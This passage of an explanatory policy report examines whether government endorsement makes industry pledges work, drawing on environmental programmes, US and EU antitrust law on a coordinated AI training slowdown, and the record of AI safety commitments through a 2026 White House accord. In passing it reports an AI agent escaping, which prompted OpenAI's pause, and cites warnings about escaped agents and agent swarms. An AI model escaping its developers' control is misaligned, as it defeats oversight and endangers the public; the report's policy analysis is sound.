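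Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Once in the programme, members improved more slowly than other firms, each year by about a ninth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary). When King and Lenox compared firms only with their own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it cannot rule out an effect. The safer conclusion is that the programme showed no sign of speeding up its members' improvement.

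The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in the same decade. After 1990 the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the programme drew critics' attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

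Responsible Care later won recognition from governments. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by pointing out that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had formally recognised the programme as a leading initiative. He also said the industry had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification. The recognition came too late to affect the years King and Lenox studied, but it shows that a programme can win official approval without good evidence that it changed its members' behaviour.

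America's nuclear power operators had more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful and described the federal nuclear regulator as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings about a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The threat model predicts this success, because members knew that the regulator could close them down if they ignored the institute. Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they are under much greater pressure to get ahead of one another than the nuclear operators were, because, as Rees noted, regulation limited competition between the operators.

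According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded more broadly that effective programmes discipline their members through outside pressure or the threat of regulation, and have someone impartial to check compliance.

### Praise and awards from an agency

The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the 33/50 programme from 1991 to 1995. It invited firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, with the goal of reducing total releases from 1988 levels by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes the agency's support as cooperation, positive feedback and awards. The programme is therefore a closer test of praise alone than the other two.

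Praise seemed to attract firms. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that chemical firms joined partly for the public recognition. EPA (1999) announced in its final report that the programme had exceeded its goals.

Meeting the goals does not prove that the programme caused the cuts. The baseline year was 1988, so the totals include three years of reductions before the programme existed. Two of the 17 chemicals were being phased out separately because they damaged the ozone layer. Others were on a list of hazardous air pollutants that the government was preparing to regulate, which gave firms another reason to cut them.

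Economists who have tried to separate these causes disagree. Khanna and Damon found that participants cut their releases significantly more than other firms. Innes and Sam (2008) report that Vidovic and Neha Khanna disputed this in 2007, arguing that the effect vanishes once the analysis accounts for changes over time that affected all firms. (Madhu Khanna worked on the other studies.) Vidovic and Khanna (2011) again found little evidence that participation had reduced pollution.

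In *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), Bi and Khanna found that participants cut their releases faster, though the effect was weaker when they used data on which firms, rather than which facilities, had joined. In a later paper, *Inducing pollution prevention adoption*, they found that participants were 38 per cent more likely than others to adopt practices that prevent pollution at its source, and that those that adopted them cut their releases of the programme's chemicals by 52 per cent.

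The last result is the best support for the programme, since it identifies a way joining could have lowered releases. But estimates of the overall effect depend too much on the method and data for anyone to be confident that praise and awards did much.

### A ceremony with the vice president

The government went further with Climate Challenge, a programme to reduce greenhouse gases from power generation. The Department of Energy signed a general agreement with the electricity industry's associations in 1994, and then agreements with individual utilities. Many utilities signed in March 1995 at a ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore. The department said openly that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". It also suggested that a future law might give utilities credit for early cuts.

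Under the agreements, utilities set their own commitments, faced no penalty for missing them, and could leave at any time. By 2000 the programme had 124 agreements, and their signatories had generated about 60 per cent of American utilities' electricity in 1990.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, compared 132 large utilities: 62 that joined at the ceremony, 21 that joined later and 49 that stayed out. They first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, join late or stay out, based on features such as its size, its past spending on pollution control and the political pressure in its state. They then used these probabilities to explain each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity between 1996 and 2000.

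Participants as a group cut their emissions no more than utilities outside the programme. Early joiners cut theirs significantly more, but late joiners did not. The size of the early joiners' advantage is uncertain because Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a relative fall of 14.1 per cent, but their worked example, in which emissions go from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, implies about 70 per cent.

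The utilities that appeared on stage with the vice president cut their emissions more than the rest, but any of several earlier differences could explain this. They tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, they were better known, and they had already spent more on pollution controls. They had also helped to write the programme's rules.

The late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than even the utilities that never joined. Some may have wanted to escape criticism. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group listed Virginia Power among the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not signed up. In October 1996 the department announced that participants' commitments added up to almost half the cuts the United States had promised at the 1992 Earth Summit. Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that firms joining after this may have thought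 the programme had already succeeded and their contribution was unnecessary. If so, the government weakened its own programme by declaring success when firms had only made promises.

The same could happen to a pledge on frontier training. A developer that signs after the ceremony gets much of the credit with less scrutiny, and officials may be slow to complain because a long list of signatories makes the pledge look successful. Delmas and Montes-Sancho think early joiners, who were making the actual effort, may have tolerated idle latecomers because quitting would have attracted attention and might have ended the agreement.

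### Separating endorsement from the choice to join

Firms chose whether to join each of the three programmes. Statistical methods can adjust for differences that researchers can measure, such as size or past investment, but not reliably for a manager's private intention to cut emissions anyway. If firms with such managers were more likely to join, a programme will seem to have caused cuts that were already planned.

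Even with a perfect adjustment, comparing participants with outsiders could at best show the effect of joining an endorsed programme, because the government had endorsed both 33/50 and Climate Challenge. To learn what the endorsement added, researchers would need similar pledges that some governments endorsed and others did not, or one pledge that gained or lost its endorsement partway through.

Comparing participants with non-participants can also hide a real benefit. A threat of regulation applies to every firm in an industry, whether or not it has signed up. If both groups cut their emissions because of the threat, a study will find no difference between them. Something like this may explain why Responsible Care's non-members improved.

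Laboratory experiments avoid self-selection because researchers decide which rules each group plays by. The recent paper *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* describes a game in which players could set a common emissions target by majority vote. Some groups also faced fines for missing it, or rated one another for an environmental prize. Most players joined the agreements, but emissions did not fall. None of the groups had a government to endorse its target or threaten a law, so the experiment is better evidence about pledges made without government involvement than about endorsement.

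Overall, the evidence is stronger for threats and inspections than for praise. The nuclear institute had a powerful regulator behind it, while the programmes that relied on goodwill have weak or disputed records. These cases are few, and none involved a handful of companies racing to build the same technology.

Researchers could study these programmes only because other laws already required firms to report their emissions. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public register shows when each frontier AI developer started a training run or how much computing power it used. Without one, a government that endorses a pledge may never learn whether its endorsement worked.

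## Whether government approval protects companies from antitrust law

Officials generally cannot waive antitrust law just by approving of what companies did. The law forbids rivals to make certain agreements that harm their customers, so AI companies that agreed to slow their training could lose in court even if a president had praised them for it. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, subscribers to four AI companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the companies had agreed to slow down.

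### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. They treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing and limits on output, as illegal per se, which means nobody has to prove actual harm to the market. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harms.

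The Supreme Court restated the three steps of the rule of reason in Ohio v. American Express (2018). First, the plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show that it also benefits competition. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Suppose four developers agree to postpone their next training runs by six months. They have not fixed a price, but their customers will wait longer for a better product and cannot switch to a rival that did not delay. Holland & Knight thinks a court could see this as a limit on output, and doubts that any safety argument would save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production. It expects courts to be more lenient toward companies that jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable.

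The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). A professional body had forbidden engineers to compete on price because it said low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court held that companies cannot justify an agreement under the Sherman Act by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and it did not consider whether low bids really were dangerous. Amodei's case for coordination comes close to that argument, because he says commercial pressure drives companies to advance faster than is safe.

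Courts are more receptive when defendants can describe a social benefit as a benefit to competition. In 1991 the Justice Department sued the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ivy League universities for agreeing on how much financial aid to offer each student. An appeals court held in 1993 that the trial judge had condemned the agreement too quickly, because it might have given poorer students a wider choice of universities. AI companies could similarly argue that customers cannot judge a model's safety and will buy more from an industry they trust. This argument would support a shared testing standard better than a shared delay. It also leaves out most of the people a swarm of AI agents could harm, since they are not the companies' customers.

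A company that slows down alone faces much less antitrust risk, because section 1 applies only to agreements. Companies may also lobby together for a law, since the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. If Congress ordered every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model in AI research, each would be obeying the law rather than a deal with its rivals. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November would therefore avoid much of the antitrust problem that voluntary coordination creates.

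Conditional pledges are riskier, even before anyone accepts them. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, said on a public call with analysts that the company would stop cutting prices if its only rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal antitrust law with the Justice Department, accused Valassis of inviting its rival to collude, and the company settled in 2006. A chief executive who publicly promises to slow down if three named competitors do the same is making a similar offer. The FTC might be more lenient about an offer meant to prevent a catastrophe, but the company would be relying on the agency's discretion.

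### What legal risk does to a pledge

A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the damage, plus legal costs. Suppose an illegal slowdown lowers the value of 10 million subscriptions by $2 a month each for six months. The damage would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs can collect the whole sum from any one of the companies involved, and that company cannot make the others pay their share.

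Such a risk makes mutual restraint less attractive. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company has reason to restrain itself if p, the probability that the others will too, is at least 2/3. Suppose the expected cost of lawsuits cuts its payoff from mutual restraint from 10 to 9. It can now expect

- 9p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 7p from restraint, and
- 6 + 2p from racing, as before.

A company needs to see at least a 0.8 probability that its rivals will limit training before it does so itself. If lawsuits cost it 2, it must be certain that they will. If lawsuits cost more than 2, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A government can prevent this by removing the legal risk, but praising the pledge does not reduce that risk.

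### What courts make of officials' approval

In the mid-1930s, surplus gasoline from small refineries was pushing down prices in the American Midwest. The major oil companies agreed that each would buy from particular small refiners, known as its "dancing partners", to keep the surplus from flooding the market. A 1933 statute, the National Industrial Recovery Act, had exempted industry agreements from antitrust law if the government formally approved them. The oil companies had no such approval, but they argued in court that federal officials had known about the buying programmes and gone along with them.

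In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of 12 companies and five individuals. The Court held that the companies had no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the programmes or "tacitly approved them", because Congress had set out an exact procedure for obtaining immunity in a 1933 statute and the companies had not followed it. Even formal approval would have protected them only until the statute expired.

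By the same reasoning, a president's signature on a pledge protects the companies only if a statute gives the president power to exempt them. The 2026 White House accord does not limit anyone's training, so this hardly matters for the accord. But if the laboratories agreed on a perplexity ceiling, they could not defend it in court by pointing out that it furthered the accord's aims.

Officials' sympathy did not protect a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., either. In 1983 they stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. An administrative judge at the FTC recommended dropping the agency's case against them because city officials thought the outcome had been beneficial. The FTC went ahead anyway, and in 1990 the Supreme Court agreed that the boycott was illegal per se.

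### Two disputes about car exhaust

Companies that cooperate on a public problem can end up delaying its solution. In the 1950s America's large carmakers agreed to share patents and research on pollution controls, saying this would clean up the air faster. The Justice Department sued them and their trade association in January 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing, partly by agreeing that no company would install a device before a common date. The companies settled that October through a consent decree, which a court can enforce. They admitted nothing but promised not to hold back one another's development of pollution controls.

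A judge might forgive a pledge to limit frontier training much more easily than what the carmakers were accused of, because the pledge delays the product people fear rather than the safety equipment. But an agreement on common AI safeguards could repeat the carmakers' alleged offence if each company promised to do no more than the most reluctant one would accept.

The second dispute was between California and the federal government. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California to make their cars cleaner than the Trump administration's planned rules would require. Within weeks the Justice Department was investigating whether the four companies had illegally agreed with one another. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a lawyer in its antitrust division, later told Congress that the division's political leaders had ordered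 the inquiry the day after Trump attacked the deal on Twitter. The department defended its decision to investigate.

Federal investigators examined the carmakers' deal despite California's support, but the federal government's hostility did not make the deal illegal. Much depended on whether each carmaker had dealt separately with California or had made a bargain with the other three. A government that wants several AI companies to slow down can reduce their legal risk by asking each for a separate promise, though this works less well if each promise depends on the others. Toymakers each promised the retailer Toys "R" Us that they would withhold popular toys from discount stores if their competitors did too. The FTC found that the toymakers had illegally agreed with one another, and an appeals court upheld the finding in 2000. A minister who carries conditional pledges from one AI company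 to the next could similarly help create an illegal agreement among them.

A US state can protect companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly adopts a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises what the companies do. A governor's statement of support is not enough. California would probably need to pass a law on frontier training and have staff oversee each company's schedule before its backing gave the companies immunity.

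### What does give protection

Four legal routes offer more than praise, but only some of them could cover an agreement to slow training.

| Route | Protection from the Justice Department | Protection from private plaintiffs | Could it cover an agreed slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | A statement that it does not currently intend to sue | None | Yes, if the department is willing |
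| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No per se rule for covered joint research | No per se rule; ordinary instead of triple damages | Probably not |
| Section 708 agreement | A defence in court | A defence in court | Perhaps, if officials sponsor it |
| Exemption by statute | Whatever Congress grants | Whatever Congress grants | Yes, if Congress says so |

Companies can ask the Justice Department's antitrust division for a **business review letter**. They describe a planned agreement and answer the division's questions, and the division says publicly whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In April 2020 the division took only days to clear a plan by medical suppliers to work with federal agencies on distributing protective equipment during the pandemic. But the letter does not bind the FTC, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the division can change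 its mind. According to Mondaq, a legal publisher, official guidance can still influence courts in private and state cases.

The division's leadership also changes quickly. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi took over as acting head after his predecessor left within a year. In April he said he was open to "creative solutions" for AI companies but would still crack down on unlawful collaboration. By September Stanley Woodward was in charge. A company planning a slowdown of a year or two cannot count on the official who cleared it still being in office when it ends.

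The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Participants who notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of making their agreement also face only ordinary damages if they lose an antitrust suit. In the example above, the award would fall from $360 million to $120 million. The Act would suit a joint laboratory that studied how to monitor AI agents. It does not cover most promises by the participants to limit their other research, so companies could not expect it to protect an added clause delaying their own training runs.

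Companies that keep to the terms of a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act have a defence against both government and private antitrust suits. An authorised official has to start the process by finding that conditions may directly threaten national defence and then inviting the companies to talks. Officials chair the meetings and keep a full transcript. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it.

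Section 708 fits a pledge on frontier training better than the first two routes, because it protects companies from lawsuits by their own customers and requires officials to attend the companies' meetings. Administrations have generally used it to increase the supply of things such as tankers or medical equipment, and a court might question its use to limit production. Using Section 708 would also require the administration to declare officially that the danger was real, although the president called the warnings a hoax in September.

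Congress can pass a statute that exempts a specific kind of agreement from antitrust law. In 1990 it gave television companies three years to agree on voluntary guidelines about violence on screen, but did not allow them to organise a boycott. A similar law could let AI companies discuss training schedules while still forbidding them to discuss prices.

Companies that receive an exemption must stay within its conditions. After the financial aid case, Congress let universities agree on how to assess students' needs as long as they admitted students without regard to their ability to pay. In 2022 former students sued a group of leading universities, claiming that some had favoured the children of wealthy donors and so lost their protection. Many of the universities paid to settle. An AI company with an exemption could face a similar lawsuit if it discussed its product plans at a meeting about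 safety.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

The case against the AI companies, Buist v. Anthropic, began in a federal court in northern California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which makes a subscription worth less.

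The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself for safety, but they object to what they call the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not mind the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

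According to the complaint, the companies coordinated mostly on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. The complaint also cites the employees' July letter as an early sign of coordination. This is weak evidence of an agreement. Neither Altman nor Musk promised to slow down, and the employees asked only for government support, which companies may legally seek together. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals often behave alike without one.

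A remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, may help the plaintiffs more. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said OpenAI had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. That shows the three companies had a chance to discuss the pace of training, but not that they did. If the court lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal emails and notes from any meetings. They would also have to prove a loss, but they sued only six days after the statements, when subscribers had hardly had time to suffer one.

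### The request for an exemption

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes his essay, in which he wrote that the government need not take part in talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

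OpenAI was less sure that an actual slowdown would be legal. Abdullahi (2026) reported on 14 September, in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, that the company wanted Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law. This does not necessarily contradict Altman, because companies can discuss how to test models without a waiver and still need one before they compare training schedules.

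On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson became the first Trump official to reply. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and said Trump would set the government's AI policy. Mondaq also quotes him as saying that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies want to shut out competitors. Three weeks later, the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, attributed the phrase to the whole administration.

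Woodward was friendlier, though he too thought that existing law left enough room. He said on 17 September that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked for one. Perfil reports that the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover new threats from AI. That guidance, from 2014, says that companies can usually share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. It would be a good model for warnings about escaped AI agents, but less help with an agreement to delay training, because it separates technical threat data from competitive matters such as output and strategic plans.

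Two Biden administration officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing law deals with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. His real disagreement with Amodei is that he denied companies have to coordinate to make safe products.

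The companies continued to seek antitrust relief, and by 7 October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig. That exemption would go well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

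By early December there was still no public sign of an exemption or of new antitrust guidance on AI safety. The Justice Department published guidance on AI on 3 December, but it covers how prosecutors should assess businesses' supervision of their AI systems, as STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) shows. A task force that Woodward helps to lead produced the guidance, so he had an opportunity to address joint slowdowns but has not yet taken it.

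### Whether the companies need an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. The most common answer was that such rivals need no exemption but would benefit from guidance. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they could not be relied on to avoid the risks by themselves. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not publish a count of the answers, so they give at best a rough idea of expert opinion.

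Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption "a ruse", a charge more about the companies' motives than the law.

The companies can reply that the law has become less clear. The agencies used to publish guidelines on which kinds of collaboration between competitors were safe. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024 and that the agencies had issued no replacement by July 2026. Ferguson himself complained that the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark". But the old guidelines would not have settled the question, because their main safe zone covered collaborations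 with no more than 20 per cent of a market, and the leading AI developers together have far more.

The experts' preference for guidance also has a weakness, which is that guidance cannot overrule the Supreme Court. One of the Chamber's contributors came close to identifying this problem. The contributor doubted that agencies may weigh safety against lost competition at all, given the Court's 1978 engineers' case, but still wanted guidance instead of an exemption. Companies would learn from guidance what Ferguson and Woodward intend to do, but subscribers could still sue them.

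Both sides are partly right, because they tend to have different agreements in mind. Companies probably need no exemption to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models or design tests together, and a business review letter would reassure their lawyers. Agreeing to postpone training runs carries a serious antitrust risk that neither a letter nor a speech can remove. For that, companies would need an exemption, a section 708 agreement or a law that orders each of them to wait, any of which would require officials to do far more than endorse the pledge.

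### European competition law

American protection would not shield the companies from European competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to slow frontier training fits that description closely. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), discussing pricing software, notes that European enforcers do not need to prove a formal agreement, because an exchange of information between competitors can be enough.

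In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for conduct much like that alleged in the American case of 1969. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

National governments' approval gives companies little protection here too. A task force appointed by Ireland's agriculture minister recommended that the country's beef processors cut their excess capacity together, and they drew up a plan to reduce it by a quarter. The European Court of Justice held in 2008 that the plan restricted competition by its purpose, even if it might help the industry.

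European law allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In 1999 the Commission accepted an agreement by washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because it would benefit the environment. AI companies could cite that decision in support of shared safety standards. However, the washing-machine makers kept competing to build better machines, and a pledge to limit frontier training restricts that kind of competition.

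## How AI pledges fared after governments endorsed them

Governments have endorsed AI companies' pledges at least four times since 2023: twice at the White House, once at a summit in Seoul, and once through state-linked bodies in China. Most of these promises concern testing, security and disclosure. Only the Seoul pledge includes a promise to stop developing a dangerous model. The four cases are therefore better evidence of whether companies keep endorsed promises than of whether they would train less.

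### Eight promises to the White House, 2023

In July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They had agreed on eight commitments with his officials. In a fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the administration announced it had "secured" the commitments and would follow them with an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

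The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and to let outsiders do the same. They also promised to share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated content and publish what their models can and cannot do. The last two commitments were to study AI's risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as climate change. None of these commitments limits training. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and although the companies promised to test and guard such models, they made no promise to delay them.

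Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by requiring developers to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The reports were confidential, but they would have given officials something like the register of training runs that researchers lack. Trump repealed the order on the first day of his second term, and KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* notes that his administration also cancelled the duty to share test results. Congress did not pass the promised legislation. The companies had said they intended to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues, so the pledge nominally still stands after the repeal of the order that was supposed to strengthen it.

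### How well the signers kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signers on the eight commitments, which they broke into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool. A company got a 1 on an indicator if they found documents showing that it had done what the indicator described, and a 0 otherwise.

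The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, which is 25 of the 30 indicators if all count equally, and Apple came last with 13 per cent. The next five were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, not necessarily in that order, all with at least 60 per cent. All six companies that scored highest belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety.

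Companies that signed early tended to score higher, as early joiners did in the Climate Challenge programme for electricity companies. In both cases, the early signers differed from the later ones before they signed. Most of the early AI signers were building the leading models of the day and already employed people to test them.

Scores also varied widely by commitment. On six of the eight, at least one company got full marks, and on five, at least one got nothing. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average score was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged only about half of the available points. This commitment matters most to a pledge on frontier training, because a thief who copied a paused company's weights could continue training from where the company had stopped. But some of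 the zeros are less alarming than they look, because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time and several signers did little model development of their own.

The scores rely on public evidence, so they can understate or overstate what a company did. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to explain how it guards its weights. A zero may therefore mean that the company did nothing or that it did the work without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues also deliberately excluded leaks, news reports and outside analysis, so a company could earn a point for describing a practice that it carried out badly.

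The search dates are a bigger problem for judging endorsement. The AI search covered everything since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed and about 18 months before Apple did. OpenAI had already published a long account of its red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023. A company could therefore score highly because its behaviour matched its promises, even if it changed nothing after making them. Wang and colleagues recognise this gap and recommend that, six months after signing, companies report what they have done, partly to show whether they would have done it anyway.

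### The promise to stop, made in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, to assess its models against them, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

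This is the closest any government has come to co-sponsoring a pledge to limit frontier training, because the word "develop" covers training as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, decides whether a model has crossed them, and can change its policy. In April 2025 OpenAI added to its safety policy that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic dropped its own similar promise in February 2026. The host governments had no way to penalize either company.

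The signers had also promised to publish their safety policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that 12 of the 20 signers had published one by that March. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs within days of the deadline, although some of them had had nine months to do it. Of the evidence in the four cases, this timing is the best sign that a government-backed pledge changed what companies did.

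However, the change was mostly nominal. xAI's document was a draft that applied only to future models, and the company took six months to update it instead of the planned three. Eight signers, including all three Chinese ones, had published nothing that METR counted. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its pledge because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish detailed safety information until weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

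California has since turned part of the Seoul pledge into law. Since January 2026, the largest frontier developers have had to publish a safety policy and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. Unlike the Seoul pledge, the law makes a company's published policy binding, but it does not require the policy to include a promise to stop training. A company may also weaken its policy if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

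OpenAI's pause in September 2026 looks more like what the signers promised in Seoul than any earlier action does. But OpenAI paused because an agent escaped, and there is little reason to credit a summit held more than two years earlier.

### China's commitments of December 2024

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at the summit itself. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed China's own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that the Seoul commitments probably inspired the Chinese ones, because the two texts are so similar and in places identical. Both cover red-teaming, openness about what models can do, and company structures for managing risk. The Chinese text goes further on data security and open-source models.

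The Chinese companies did not promise to set red lines or to say what they would do if a model crossed one, which is the part of the Seoul pledge that matters most for training. Singer suggests such limits may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The government endorsed the commitments without a ceremony or a minister's signature. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group that the ministry guides, led the work. Singer describes the government's backing as implicit but thinks it gives the commitments particular weight, because Chinese industry initiatives usually follow official priorities.

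A Chinese signer also has a reason to take the alliance seriously. The alliance produced an earlier industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and according to Singer, that work formed the basis of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In the economic models of pollution, firms accept a voluntary agreement to avoid a law, whereas in China a pledge can be an early draft of the law. A company that ignores the pledge may therefore only be delaying compliance.

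Little is known about whether the 17 companies have kept their promises, and nobody appears to have scored them as Wang and colleagues scored the American signers. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025, within a month of signing, with a technical report that contained almost nothing about safety tests. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation to the revised version that *Nature* published that September. That version had been through peer review, so the addition may owe more to the reviewers than to the pledge.

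### The White House accord of 2026

The accord that Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI is 308 words long. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that the "super intelligence" in its title means AI in general, since that is the name Trump prefers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

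1. Technical controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problem.
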